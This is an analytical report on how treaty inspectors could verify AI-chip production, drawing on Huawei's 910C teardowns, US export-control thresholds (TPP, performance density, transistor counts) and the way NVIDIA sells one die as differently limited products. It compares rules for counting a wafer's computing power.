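In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had finished its initial analyses of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's next accelerator. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the processor dies. TechInsights also found an older type of high-bandwidth memory. A longer copy of Bloomberg's text, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, identifies the memory as HBM2E, made by Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another.

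A laboratory with only one 910C would have missed one of the two memory suppliers. Similarly, the 16 GB versions of the Kirin 9030 that Ahmad and Wagner obtained contained memory from either Samsung or the Chinese company CXMT. Chipmakers often buy interchangeable parts from several suppliers, so an inspector who wants to know all the sources of a product has to open more than one unit.

The memory's origin does not show when Huawei acquired it or whether the sale was legal. According to a CSIS report summarised by TrendForce, a market research firm, Huawei had stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory for more than a year of production.

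### What a few bought samples can establish

Bloomberg wrote that Huawei used the foreign parts in "at least some" of its accelerators. A December 2025 letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025), said that available evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip "was not made in China". That may be true of most 910Cs, but a few samples aren't enough to show it.

Suppose an inspector draws two chips at random from everything Huawei has produced and finds TSMC dies in both. If TSMC's share of the chips is p, the chance of this is p², which is below 5% only when p is less than about 22%. The inspector can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that TSMC's share is at least 22%. To show with the same confidence that the share is at least 95%, the inspector would need 59 random chips, all with TSMC dies.

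Even that calculation doesn't apply to teardown firms, because they analyse whatever chips they can get. Chips on the resale market may come from older batches or particular customers. If SMIC had started making dies for newer batches, a firm that bought only older stock would have missed the change.

Teardowns also didn't show how many dies TSMC had made. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* notes that the number was still unclear after the discovery. CSIS later put it at more than two million, based on industry sources, and Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly three million.

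The reported value of the wafers provides a rough check on the die estimates. If each wafer cost $10,000, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers. Two million dies would mean 40 per wafer, and three million would mean 60. Both are plausible for a large accelerator, so the check supports the order of magnitude but doesn't show which estimate is closer. An inspector could use the fab's wafer records instead of this estimate.

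Random sampling at the fab would not have exposed this diversion by itself. The House committee's chairman dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024. If the fab made 600,000 wafers a year, as in the earlier example, 25,000 Sophgo wafers would be one in 24, and the inspector's 717 samples would include about 30 of them. Each would presumably have matched the layout Sophgo submitted, because the deception was about who the customer was.

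The chip's design might have revealed the order's link to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm suspected acting as a Huawei* reports that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the Ascend 910 that TSMC had once made for Huawei. An inspecting body could compare each newly declared layout with the fab's older layouts and with images of dies from chips already in use.

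## Telling an AI accelerator from other logic chips

An inspector who knows which fab and process made a die still has to decide whether it is an AI accelerator. In notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, calls AI chips "easily differentiated" from others made with the same processes, such as smartphone chips. It cites their large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity and matrix-multiply units, "among other factors", but says this describes current chips and that designs will change.

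MIRI suggests that governments could prohibit all new AI chips if monitoring proved infeasible, but inspectors would still have to tell AI chips from other chips to confirm that fabs were complying.

MIRI's two signs work well for phone processors, its own example, but less well for graphics chips, server processors and accelerators that don't use HBM.

### Features of an accelerator and when they appear

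Circuits that multiply and add take up much of an AI accelerator's die, and the memory and links that supply them with numbers take up much of the rest.

| Feature | Typical accelerator | Earliest stage when an inspector could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | Close to the largest size a scanner can print, or several dies in one package | First patterned layer |
| Arithmetic arrays | Hundreds of identical units across much of the die | Transistor layers |
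| On-chip memory | Tens or hundreds of megabytes in regular blocks | Transistor layers |
| Memory interfaces | A block several millimetres long at the edge for each HBM stack | Transistor layers, with the matching contacts on the finished wafer |
| Chip-to-chip links | Rows of fast transmitters and receivers along an edge | Transistor layers, with the matching contacts on the finished wafer |
| Missing functions | No modem, camera or display circuits | Transistor layers, but only in an image of the whole die |
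| HBM capacity | Tens or hundreds of gigabytes | Packaging |

The memory interfaces are easy to recognise. A stack of HBM3, the type in most H100s, has 1,024 data lines and is about 11 mm wide, so its interface takes up a long stretch of the die's edge. The H100 has six interfaces, three along each long side. Contact spacing is another clue. A die that sits beside HBM on a shared silicon base usually has contacts about 40 to 55 µm apart, while a large die in an ordinary package has them 130 µm apart or more. This difference would be visible in a photograph of a finished wafer.

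However, an HBM interface shows only that a die can use HBM. The memory capacity, one of MIRI's two signs, depends on which stacks the packaging plant attaches, so an inspector can't check it on a wafer.

Missing functions are weak evidence that a chip is an AI accelerator. Apple's A17 Pro phone processor has no modem, because the phones that use it carry a separate modem chip. A violator could also add a small camera or display block to an accelerator to make it look like a phone processor.

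An infrared image taken through the back of the die can show repeated blocks, but not whether they multiply numbers or handle network traffic. The inspector can check the declared layout for what each block should be. If the inspector doubts the layout, a laboratory can expose part of one block and examine its cells with an electron microscope.

### Total processing performance and performance density

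US export controls define restricted AI chips by how much arithmetic they can do. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest TPP applies.

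The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It performs half as many 16-bit operations, which gives almost the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length stops a designer from lowering a chip's rating by quoting its speed at a different precision.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. That area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, such as the fin-shaped ones in the H100. The H100's performance density is 15,832 / 814, or 19.4.

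The US control list has two tiers:

- The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92.

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 escapes both tiers if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

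The density test stops buyers from getting around the TPP limit with many small chips. A 200 mm² die as dense as the H100 would have a TPP of about 3,900, below the limit of 4,800, but its density would still put it in the upper tier. A designer could lower the density by adding idle silicon, but this gets expensive. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need about 794 mm² to leave the upper tier and more than 2,900 mm² to leave the lower one.

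The first version of the controls, in 2022, covered only chips that also had fast links to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which had the same arithmetic performance as the earlier A100 accelerator but slower links. In 2023, the Commerce Department tightened the limits after learning that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as controlled ones for training AI models. An inspector should therefore treat fast links as supporting evidence, because a designer can slow them down and keep most of the chip's value.

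### Eight chips compared

The table gives figures for eight chips. Most of the areas and transistor counts come from manufacturers, while those marked "about" are outside estimates. The TPP and density are calculated from each chip's peak speed.

| Chip | Die area (mm²) | Transistors (billions) | 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100, data-centre accelerator | 814 | 80 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 |
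| Apple A17 Pro, phone processor | about 104 | 19 | 35 | 280 | 2.7 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090, gaming graphics chip | 750 | 92 | 838 | 6,704 | 8.9 |
| Intel Xeon 8480+, server processor | about 1,600 in four dies | Not published | 229 at 2 GHz | 1,835 | 1.1 |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 4, network switch | Not published | 31 | No matrix units | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| AMD Versal VC1902, programmable chip | Not published | about 37 | 133 | 1,064 | Unknown |
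| Groq LPU, accelerator without HBM | 725 | 26.8 | 750 | 6,000 | 8.3 |
| AMD MI300X, accelerator made of chiplets | about 2,400 in 12 dies | 153 | 2,615 | 20,920 | 8.7 |

The phone processor is easy to tell from an AI accelerator. Its AI block is a small part of a die that also holds processor cores, graphics, and camera and display circuits. Matching the TPP of one H100 would take 57 of these chips.

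An inspector who can see the switch's blocks can also recognize it. It has fast transmitters and receivers around the edge, and packet buffers and lookup tables inside, but no large arrays of multipliers. HBM alone is not reliable evidence of an AI accelerator, though, because Broadcom's Jericho chips, which route traffic between networks, use HBM to store waiting packets.

The gaming chip is much harder to classify. It has more transistors than the H100, and its complete die has 768 matrix units, compared with 576 on the H100's complete die. Each unit does a quarter as many 16-bit multiply-adds per clock cycle, so an inspector who counted units without comparing their size would rank the two chips wrongly. The gaming chip uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, lacks the H100's fast links, and has display outputs and circuits for tracing light rays. MIRI's two signs would therefore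 conflict. NVIDIA also sells the same die for data centres.

The chip's TPP is above the upper tier's limit, so the US controls cover it even though it is a gaming product. By TPP, 38 of these cards would exceed the 16-H100 limit that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets for unmonitored clusters. But TPP doesn't measure memory speed or the links between chips, so 38 of the cards would be less useful than 16 H100s for training a large model.

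Server processors can show both of MIRI's signs without being AI accelerators. The Xeon in the table has a matrix unit in each of its 56 cores. Intel also sells a version with 64 GB of HBM, the Xeon Max, mainly for scientific computing. Its TPP is about a ninth of the H100's.

A programmable chip gets its function from a file that the customer loads after manufacture, so the silicon doesn't show how the chip will be used. AMD's VC1902, for example, has a visible array of 400 small processors that AMD calls AI Engines. If a treaty defined accelerators by purpose, the parties could argue indefinitely over whether this chip counts. A TPP limit would settle the question if it were set at any of the US thresholds, because the chip's TPP of 1,064 is below all of them.

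A treaty definition of AI accelerators that required HBM would miss Groq's chip, which relies on 230 MB of on-chip memory instead. At six transistors per bit, that memory accounts for at least 11 billion of the chip's 26.8 billion transistors. Cerebras's accelerators don't use HBM inside the package either, but they are probably easy to recognize because each one covers most of a wafer.

A packaged MI300X would be easy to recognise by its eight stacks of HBM. Its eight compute dies would be harder to recognise on a wafer, because each covers about 115 mm², roughly the size of a phone processor, and the HBM interfaces are on the four base dies underneath. Arithmetic performance distinguishes the compute die from a phone processor. Its TPP is about 2,600, more than nine times that of the A17 Pro, which has a similar area.

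| Chip | HBM interface visible on the die | Matrix arithmetic | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Yes | Most of the die | Clearly an accelerator |
| A17 Pro | No | One small block | Clearly not an accelerator |
| Tomahawk 4 | No | None | Clearly not an accelerator |
| Groq LPU | No | Large arrays | Clearly an accelerator, but HBM test misses it |
| MI300X compute die | No | Most of the die | Clear from its arithmetic, but HBM test misses it |
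| RTX 5090 | No | Hundreds of smaller units | Disputed |
| Xeon 8480+ and Xeon Max | Only on the Max | A unit in each core | Disputed |
| VC1902 | No | An array on part of the die | Disputed |

Dense matrix arithmetic is a better sign of an AI accelerator than HBM is. A designer can move the memory interfaces to another die or replace HBM with on-chip memory, but an accelerator can't work without its multipliers. An inspector would do best to estimate how much matrix arithmetic a die can perform and use memory, links and missing functions as supporting evidence.

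### What a die reveals and what needs a working chip

The silicon shows how many operations a chip can perform per clock cycle, but the number it can perform per second also depends on the clock speed. The Groq chip has four square arrays of 320 by 320 multipliers, or 409,600 in all. Each multiplies and adds once per cycle, which counts as two operations. At 900 MHz, the arrays can perform 737 trillion operations per second, close to Groq's advertised 750 trillion. With 8-bit numbers, the arrays' TPP is about 5,900.

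If the designer declared a clock speed of 700 MHz instead, the TPP would be about 4,590, below the limit of 4,800. The chip would still be in the upper tier because its density would be 6.3. Below about 655 MHz, it would drop to the lower tier. The silicon would be the same at each of these speeds, and the owner might be able to raise the clock speed later with better cooling, so an inspector would need to run the chip at the highest speed it can sustain or assume a typical maximum for the process.

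The Xeon's clock speed determines whether its TPP is above or below the lower tier's limit of 2,400. Each core can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, so with 56 cores the TPP is 1,835 at the processor's 2 GHz base speed and about 2,750 at 3 GHz.

An inspector also needs to know which bit lengths the multipliers support. Circuit extraction can establish this, but checking the designer's documents or testing a working chip would be quicker. Testing a working chip also shows how many arithmetic units the manufacturer left switched on.

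Memory bandwidth also can't be determined from the die alone. A laboratory could count the data lines, which total 6,144 for six HBM interfaces with 1,024 lines each. Reaching 6,500 gigabytes a second would require each line to carry about 8.5 gigabits a second, and the speed of each line depends on the memory and on how the manufacturer sets up the chip.

Examining a die cannot establish whether a company designed or marketed it for data centres. That part of the US definition depends on sales material and customers.

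### Transistor counts in the foundry rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, explains why the US government didn't rely on TPP alone when it told chipmakers to presume that advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips. Customers can misstate a chip's performance, and their contracts can forbid the fab to study the design file. Even with the file, a fab can struggle to work out how fast the chip will be.

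The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, therefore chose quantities that are easier to verify. The fab knows which process it used, and it can establish the transistor count with the packaging company. A chipmaker or packager can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The chip's designer is on a US government list of approved companies, or qualifies as an "authorized" designer by being based in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States and agreeing to report information.
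- The fab packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the transistor count is below a limit.
- An approved packaging company attests to the same thing.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Under the earlier guidance, from 2023, fabs were supposed to investigate orders for chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But the bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could still reach the performance limits. A customer could also order dies just below the threshold and have another company combine them, so the 2025 limit applies to the total number of transistors across all the dies in a package.

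The rule multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre, so nobody has to count them. TSMC's N6 process fits about 107.7 million per square millimetre by a standard formula, so the 30 billion limit corresponds to a die of 279 mm². The company's five-nanometre process fits about 138 million by a common estimate, which lowers the area to 217 mm². An inspector could therefore apply the test using only a wafer map and the name of the process.

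The result is approximate. At 138 million transistors per square millimetre, the H100 would have about 112 billion, 40% more than its actual 80 billion. An agreement using this test would need to fix a density figure for each process, or the parties could disagree about chips near the limit.

The test also produces both false positives and false negatives. The Tomahawk 4 has more than 30 billion transistors but no matrix units. Groq's accelerator has only 26.8 billion, even though its TPP is well above 4,800. The bureau considers a chip below the limit "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, but Groq's is an exception because it uses an older 14 nm process. At around 30 million transistors per square millimetre, even a die that filled a scanner's whole exposure field would have only about 26 billion, so a single die from such a process can't reach the limit.

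A chip that passes the transistor test can still be subject to the controls if its TPP is high enough. Passing only removes the presumption that the chip is controlled, so the fab has one less reason to investigate.

The burden on ordinary chips can be considerable. CSIS points out that the government could refuse an export of a chip below the performance limits if the exporter couldn't get a reliable attestation. Large designers such as NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Broadcom and Intel mostly avoid this problem because they are on the approved list and don't need to rely on transistor counts.

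A treaty inspector could use the transistor count as a first filter. In the example fab, it would rule out the 360,000 wafers of phone processors. If all the switches and server processors exceeded the limit, 240,000 wafers would remain, and only a quarter of them would carry accelerators. The filter would miss compute dies like those in the MI300X, which have about 16 billion transistors each by this formula. The US rule covers these dies by counting the transistors in the whole package, but an inspector at the fab would need to know which package each die was going into.

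### The US tests in late 2026

In August 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China suggested formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced, as one way to end doubt about whether the foundry rule still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The new rule removes the worldwide licence requirement but keeps the foundry presumption and makes it harder for some designers to overcome.

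According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies. The new rule also restores earlier licence requirements for other groups of countries, including China.

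Designers in any of these countries, or with a parent company based in one, can no longer use the transistor count to overcome the presumption. They now need approved or authorized status, according to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, in South Korea's Electronic Times. Designers elsewhere can still use the count. The change is meant to stop Chinese-backed companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into parts that each fall below the limit.

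Authorized designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December. After that date, a designer can keep authorized status for only 180 days after applying.

TPP remains in use, and the November rule applies it to whole data centres. Exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule is open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so the government could still revise it.

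In January 2026, the government set a much higher threshold for exports to China itself. According to the law firm Pillsbury, officials now review licence applications case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse them, if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100 meets both conditions. The controls still cover the same chips, but the change shows how much the acceptable level of performance depends on politics.

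Any fixed threshold also covers more products as chips improve. NVIDIA's A100, a leading accelerator in 2022, has a TPP just above 4,800, and a gaming chip now exceeds 4,800 too. The A17 Pro would still have to become about 17 times faster to reach it. An agreement would need a way to revise its thresholds, and inspectors would have to judge each chip by the threshold that applied when the fab made it.

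### False alarms among 720 samples

Even an accurate classification test would raise false alarms almost every year. Of the 720 wafers in the earlier sampling plan, 72 carry declared accelerators and 648 carry other products. If the test mistakes 1% of those other wafers for accelerators, it will wrongly flag six or seven in an average year. An honest fab would have a more than 99% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

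Suppose the fab had also made 100,000 undeclared accelerators on 2,500 wafers. The sample would contain about three of those wafers, so about a third of the nine or ten flagged wafers would be real violations. A single flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, and treating it as proof would soon discredit the agreement. To reduce an honest fab's chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, the test would have to wrongly flag only about one in 12,600 wafers.

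A second examination of just the flagged dies is more practical. A fast single-beam electron microscope takes 3.8 days to image one layer of an H100-sized die, so imaging one layer of six or seven flagged dies would take about 25 days. The laboratory could do this with one microscope, although delayering would add work.

These figures assume that errors are random, but most would depend on the chip's design. If the test misclassifies one network switch as an accelerator, it will probably misclassify every switch of that design. A design that accounted for a tenth of the fab's switch and server wafers would appear in the sample about 22 times a year and could cause a false alarm each time. Thoroughly examining one die of that design would explain all of these alarms.

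The inspecting body should therefore classify each design once, when the company declares it. Reviewers would have the layout, the intended clock speed and the designer's explanation, and could settle disputes before production. If a fab made 300 designs and reviewers disagreed about 1% of them, they would have three to resolve. Inspectors would then only have to check that each sampled die matched its approved design, which is easier than working out from an image what an unfamiliar chip is for.

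Violators could still design chips just below the threshold. If an agreement copied only the upper US tier, a company could make an 814 mm² die with a TPP of 4,700 and a density of 5.8. It would need about 3.4 of these to match the TPP of one H100. At 40 good dies per wafer, matching 100,000 H100s would take about 8,400 wafers instead of 2,500, but every wafer would comply. An agreement could close this loophole by limiting the total TPP that a fab produces, including chips below the threshold. Inspectors would then need to estimate the arithmetic capacity of gaming chips and server processors as well as accelerators.

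## Identical dies sold as different products

Dies made from one layout and one set of masks can be sold as several products with very different ratings. NVIDIA's H100 has a total processing performance (TPP, the US measure of arithmetic speed) of 15,832, more than three times the upper US limit of 4,800. The company's H20 uses the same die but has a TPP of 2,368. Classifying each design once is therefore not enough to determine how much computing power a wafer will provide.

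### Why manufacturers switch off parts of a die

Many large dies leave the fab with at least one defect. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, give a common formula for the share of dies that have none:

Y = (α / (α + D₀A))^α

Here D₀ is the average number of defects per square centimetre, A is the die's area, and α describes how evenly the defects are spread. A small α means defects cluster on a few dies, leaving more dies without defects. At 0.15 defects per square centimetre, the density Kuruppu and colleagues use as an example, an H100-sized die has 1.22 defects on average. If α is 2, about 39% of dies, or 24 of the 63 on a wafer, have no defects.

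Discarding every die with a defect would be wasteful, so designers include more cores than the product needs. The H100's die has 144 cores, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. According to NVIDIA (2022), the main version of the H100 has 132 of them switched on, and a version on a standard expansion card has 114. NVIDIA also leaves 10 of the die's 60 MB of shared cache unused. Switching off cores, which engineers call floorsweeping, allows a die with a few faulty cores to become an H100. On a flawless die, NVIDIA switches off working cores so that every H100 of the same version has the same number.

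Dies also vary in speed and power use. A die that overheats at the H100's clock speed might work well at a lower speed, so the manufacturer can put it in a different bin and sell it as a slower product.

*Virtualizing Hardware Processing Resources in a Processor*, an NVIDIA patent, explains that one chip can often qualify for several products, and that the company can consider customer demand when choosing among them. Export law is another reason to sell a good die as a lesser product.

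### Fuses, package wiring, firmware and drivers

The most permanent way to limit a chip is for the manufacturer to blow fuses after testing, cutting off the unwanted parts. In some types of fuse, this leaves a gap that is visible under an electron microscope once a laboratory has exposed it. In others, called anti-fuses, programming creates a tiny conducting path through an insulating layer, which is much harder to see. In either case, the inspector needs the design documents to know what each fuse controls, and has to check that no debugging mode can override it.

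Fuse settings differ from chip to chip, so one die can show the layout of every die on its wafer but not their fuse settings. Examining fuses under a microscope destroys the chip, so electrical tests are more practical for large numbers. In *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that works out how a GPU's active cores are distributed among its clusters, the groups into which NVIDIA arranges cores. The program takes less than a minute per GPU, and its results matched those of a debugging tool on every card they checked. One machine could test 717 chips, the annual sample in the earlier example, in about 12 hours.

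However, an inactive core may not be permanently disabled. The NVIDIA patent also describes turning working cores off in software and back on without resetting the chip. Fan and colleagues found that when an H200 (the H100's successor) is split in a certain way between two users, eight of its 132 active cores sit idle. An inspector who counts active cores therefore also needs evidence that the inactive ones are fused off.

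The manufacturer can also limit a product by leaving some of the die's contacts unconnected in the package. The die itself looks the same, but an X-ray or cross-section of the package can show the missing connections, and an electrical test can show that a link or memory channel doesn't respond. Removing the limit would require repackaging the die, which is risky and expensive but possible for a company with its own packaging plant.

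Firmware is software that runs on the chip or its circuit board and controls basic functions such as clock speed. A chip can be built to reject any firmware that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature, and Shavit lists this protection among the priorities for monitoring AI chips. The manufacturer can still sign a new version that raises a limit, such as the maximum clock speed. Inspection under a microscope can't reveal the limits set by firmware, and an electrical test measures only the current limit, which a later update could change.

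A driver runs on the owner's computer and passes work to the chip, so a limit that exists only in the driver is the easiest to remove. An inspector can test for such a limit by running the chip with a different driver. If the chip then runs faster, it wasn't enforcing the limit itself.

| Means | Who could reverse it | Microscope | Electrical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blown fuses | Nobody, unless the design includes an override | Can confirm some types, but destroys the chip | Shows which parts are inactive, not why |
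| Package wiring | Someone able to repackage the die | Can confirm it in the package, not on the die | Can confirm that a connection is dead |
| Signed firmware | The manufacturer, or someone who has its signing key | Can't confirm it | Shows only the present limit |
| Driver | Often the owner | Can't confirm it | Can show that the chip doesn't enforce it |

Electrical tests can also give misleading results if the test program is badly chosen. Kuruppu and colleagues found that an H100 can use all 132 cores for independent tasks, but only 120 at once for tasks that run in groups of four or eight. A program that used only such groups would miss 9% of the cores. They also found that the chip lowers its clock speed when it reaches its power limit, so an inspector should control the power setting and measure operations per clock cycle as well as per second.

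Some manufacturers sell upgrades that unlock existing hardware. Intel, for example, has offered server processors with built-in features that customers could pay to activate later. Since December 2024, US rules have expressly put licence keys under the same controls as the hardware or software they unlock, according to a webinar by the ESD Alliance (2026), a trade group for makers of chip-design software. A treaty would need a similar rule for any key or update that raises a chip's limit.

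### The mining limit on the RTX 3060

In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, NVIDIA released the RTX 3060 gaming card with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company wanted to keep the cards available for gamers. It said the driver, the chip and the firmware checked one another, so the limit did not depend on the driver alone.

The limit stopped working on some cards within about a month. NVIDIA released revised versions, but miners eventually got around those too. In October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using mining, NVIDIA removed the limit with an ordinary driver update, which was possible because the silicon had always been capable of full speed.

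The case is only a partial guide to AI chips. NVIDIA's limit had to detect and slow one kind of program while leaving games alone, which is harder than capping all matrix arithmetic. But the people trying to defeat it were miners, whereas a limit on AI chips might face a government with the manufacturer's help.

### The A100 and H100 families

The table gives NVIDIA's published figures for six accelerators. The 16-bit speeds are for matrix arithmetic.

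| Product | Die | Active cores | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | GA100, 826 mm² | 108 of 128 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800 | GA100 | 108 of 128 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 |
| H100 | GH100, 814 mm² | 132 of 144 | 990 | 15,832 | 900 |
| H800 | GH100 | 132 of 144 | 990 | 15,832 | 400 |
| H200 | GH100 | 132 of 144 | 990 | 15,832 | 900 |
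| H20 | GH100 | about 78 of 144 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 |

The evidence for a shared die is stronger for some of these products than for others. Fan and colleagues list the H100 and H200 under the same die. The H200's main advantage is its memory, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists as 141 GB, compared with 80 GB for the H100.

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reports that the H20 uses the H100's die and has a performance density of 2.9. Dividing the H20's TPP by that density gives an area of about 817 mm², which is consistent with the H100's die.

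The A800 and H800 almost certainly use the same dies as the A100 and H100. *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) lists 114 cores for the expansion-card H800, the same number as the expansion-card H100 has. NVIDIA would also have had little reason to pay for new masks just to slow down the links.

NVIDIA limited these products in opposite ways because the law changed. To comply with the 2022 US controls, it slowed the H800's links, as it had the A800's, and did not reduce the matrix speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that the H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific computing than for AI. DeepSeek compensated for the slow links by fitting eight fast network cards to each server and changing how it divided the training work.

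The 2023 controls dropped the test for link speed. They also barred sales of the A800 and H800 to China, as Tom's Hardware reports in *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*. NVIDIA then offered the H20, which has full-speed links but much less computing power. Its TPP is just under 2,400, where the lower US tier begins for chips of its performance density. The rules also count the whole area of a logic die, including its memory, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023). Switching off cores therefore lowers a chip's performance density without changing the silicon.

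Inactive cores explain only part of the H20's lower speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* implies that the H20 has about 78 active cores. At the H100's speed per core, these cores would perform about 585 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but the published figure is 148 trillion, so NVIDIA must also have cut each core's matrix speed to about a quarter. The specifications don't show whether it did this with fuses or firmware. If the limit is only in firmware, an update could make the H20 four times as fast.

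The 28% performance gap between the H20 and H100 in Wccftech's headline comes from a single general benchmark, while the H20's matrix speed is 85% lower. An inspector who relied on a general benchmark would barely notice the limit on matrix speed, which matters most under the US rules.

Defects can't explain most of the H20's inactive cores either. With an average of 1.22 defects per die, few dies would have 66 faulty cores, even if some defects disabled a whole cluster of 18. NVIDIA probably switched off most of the inactive cores, though they worked, to make the product legal to sell.

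The H20 can also be fast at some AI tasks despite its low TPP. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) estimated in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that it would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Generating text often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, and the H20's memory transfers 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3,350.

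### A graphics chip in gaming and data-centre cards

NVIDIA's AD102 graphics die went into both the RTX 4090 gaming card and the L20, a data-centre card for China. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* reports that the L20 has 48 GB of memory and a power limit of 275 watts. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB and a limit of 450 watts.

The gaming card is much faster. It can perform about 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 5,285, while the L20 can perform 239 trillion, for a TPP of 1,912. An inspector who assumed that the data-centre card was more powerful would be wrong, and couldn't discover the mistake from an image of the die.

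The die in the newer RTX 5090 has 192 cores, of which 170 are active in the gaming card, according to TechPowerUp. The card uses 96 of the die's 128 MB of shared cache. Workstation and server cards with the same die have more active cores.

Inspecting a die's layout and defects can therefore establish the chip's maximum capability, but not how far the manufacturer will restrict it through settings usually applied after the wafer has left the fab. An inspector who images a wafer of GH100 dies can't tell how many will become H100s and how many H20s, because the manufacturer may not have decided yet.

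### Three ways to count one wafer

If an agreement limits the total computing power a country may produce, the parties need a rule for counting dies like these. They could count each die at its full design capability, at its final test result, or at the limit the manufacturer enforces on the finished product.

Consider a hypothetical wafer with 63 GH100 dies:

- 24 flawless dies, each with 144 working cores
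- 16 dies with 140 working cores each
- 8 dies with 108 working cores each, because two of their eight clusters are faulty
- 15 dies that don't work at all

The manufacturer packages the first 40 dies and records the other 23 as scrap. All 40 pass final test as H100s with 132 active cores. The manufacturer then limits ten of them and sells those as H20s.

The wafer has 6,560 working cores. An H100 has 132, so they could provide the computing power of 49.7 H100s if somebody removed every limit and packaged the partly working dies. Customers can use the equivalent of only 31.5, because each H20 has about 15% of an H100's TPP.

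| Counting rule | Count, in H100s | Error against what the silicon could do (49.7) | Error against what customers can use (31.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design capability | 68.7 | 38% too high | 118% too high |
| Final test result | 40.0 | 20% too low | 27% too high |
| Enforced limit | 31.5 | 37% too low | None, while the limits hold |

Counting at full design capability is the hardest rule to cheat, because the inspector needs only the layout and the number of dies. But it counts defective dies as working ones, which penalises fabs with many defects. If one fab gets 40 good dies from each wafer and another gets 20, both use up their allowance at the same rate, but the second has half as many chips to sell.

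Final test results are more accurate, but they come from the manufacturer, which would gain by reporting good dies as failures. They also leave out working cores the manufacturer switched off before the test and dies it never packaged.

Counting each die by its enforced limit best describes what a customer has bought, and US export controls work roughly this way. It is also the riskiest rule, because the count can become wrong after production. If the limits on the ten H20s failed completely, the wafer's computing power would rise by the equivalent of 8.5 H100s. The example fab makes 60,000 accelerator wafers a year, so a year's output would gain the equivalent of about 510,000 H100s. That is about five times the 100,000-accelerator violation that the sampling plan aims to detect, and it could happen without any undeclared wafers.

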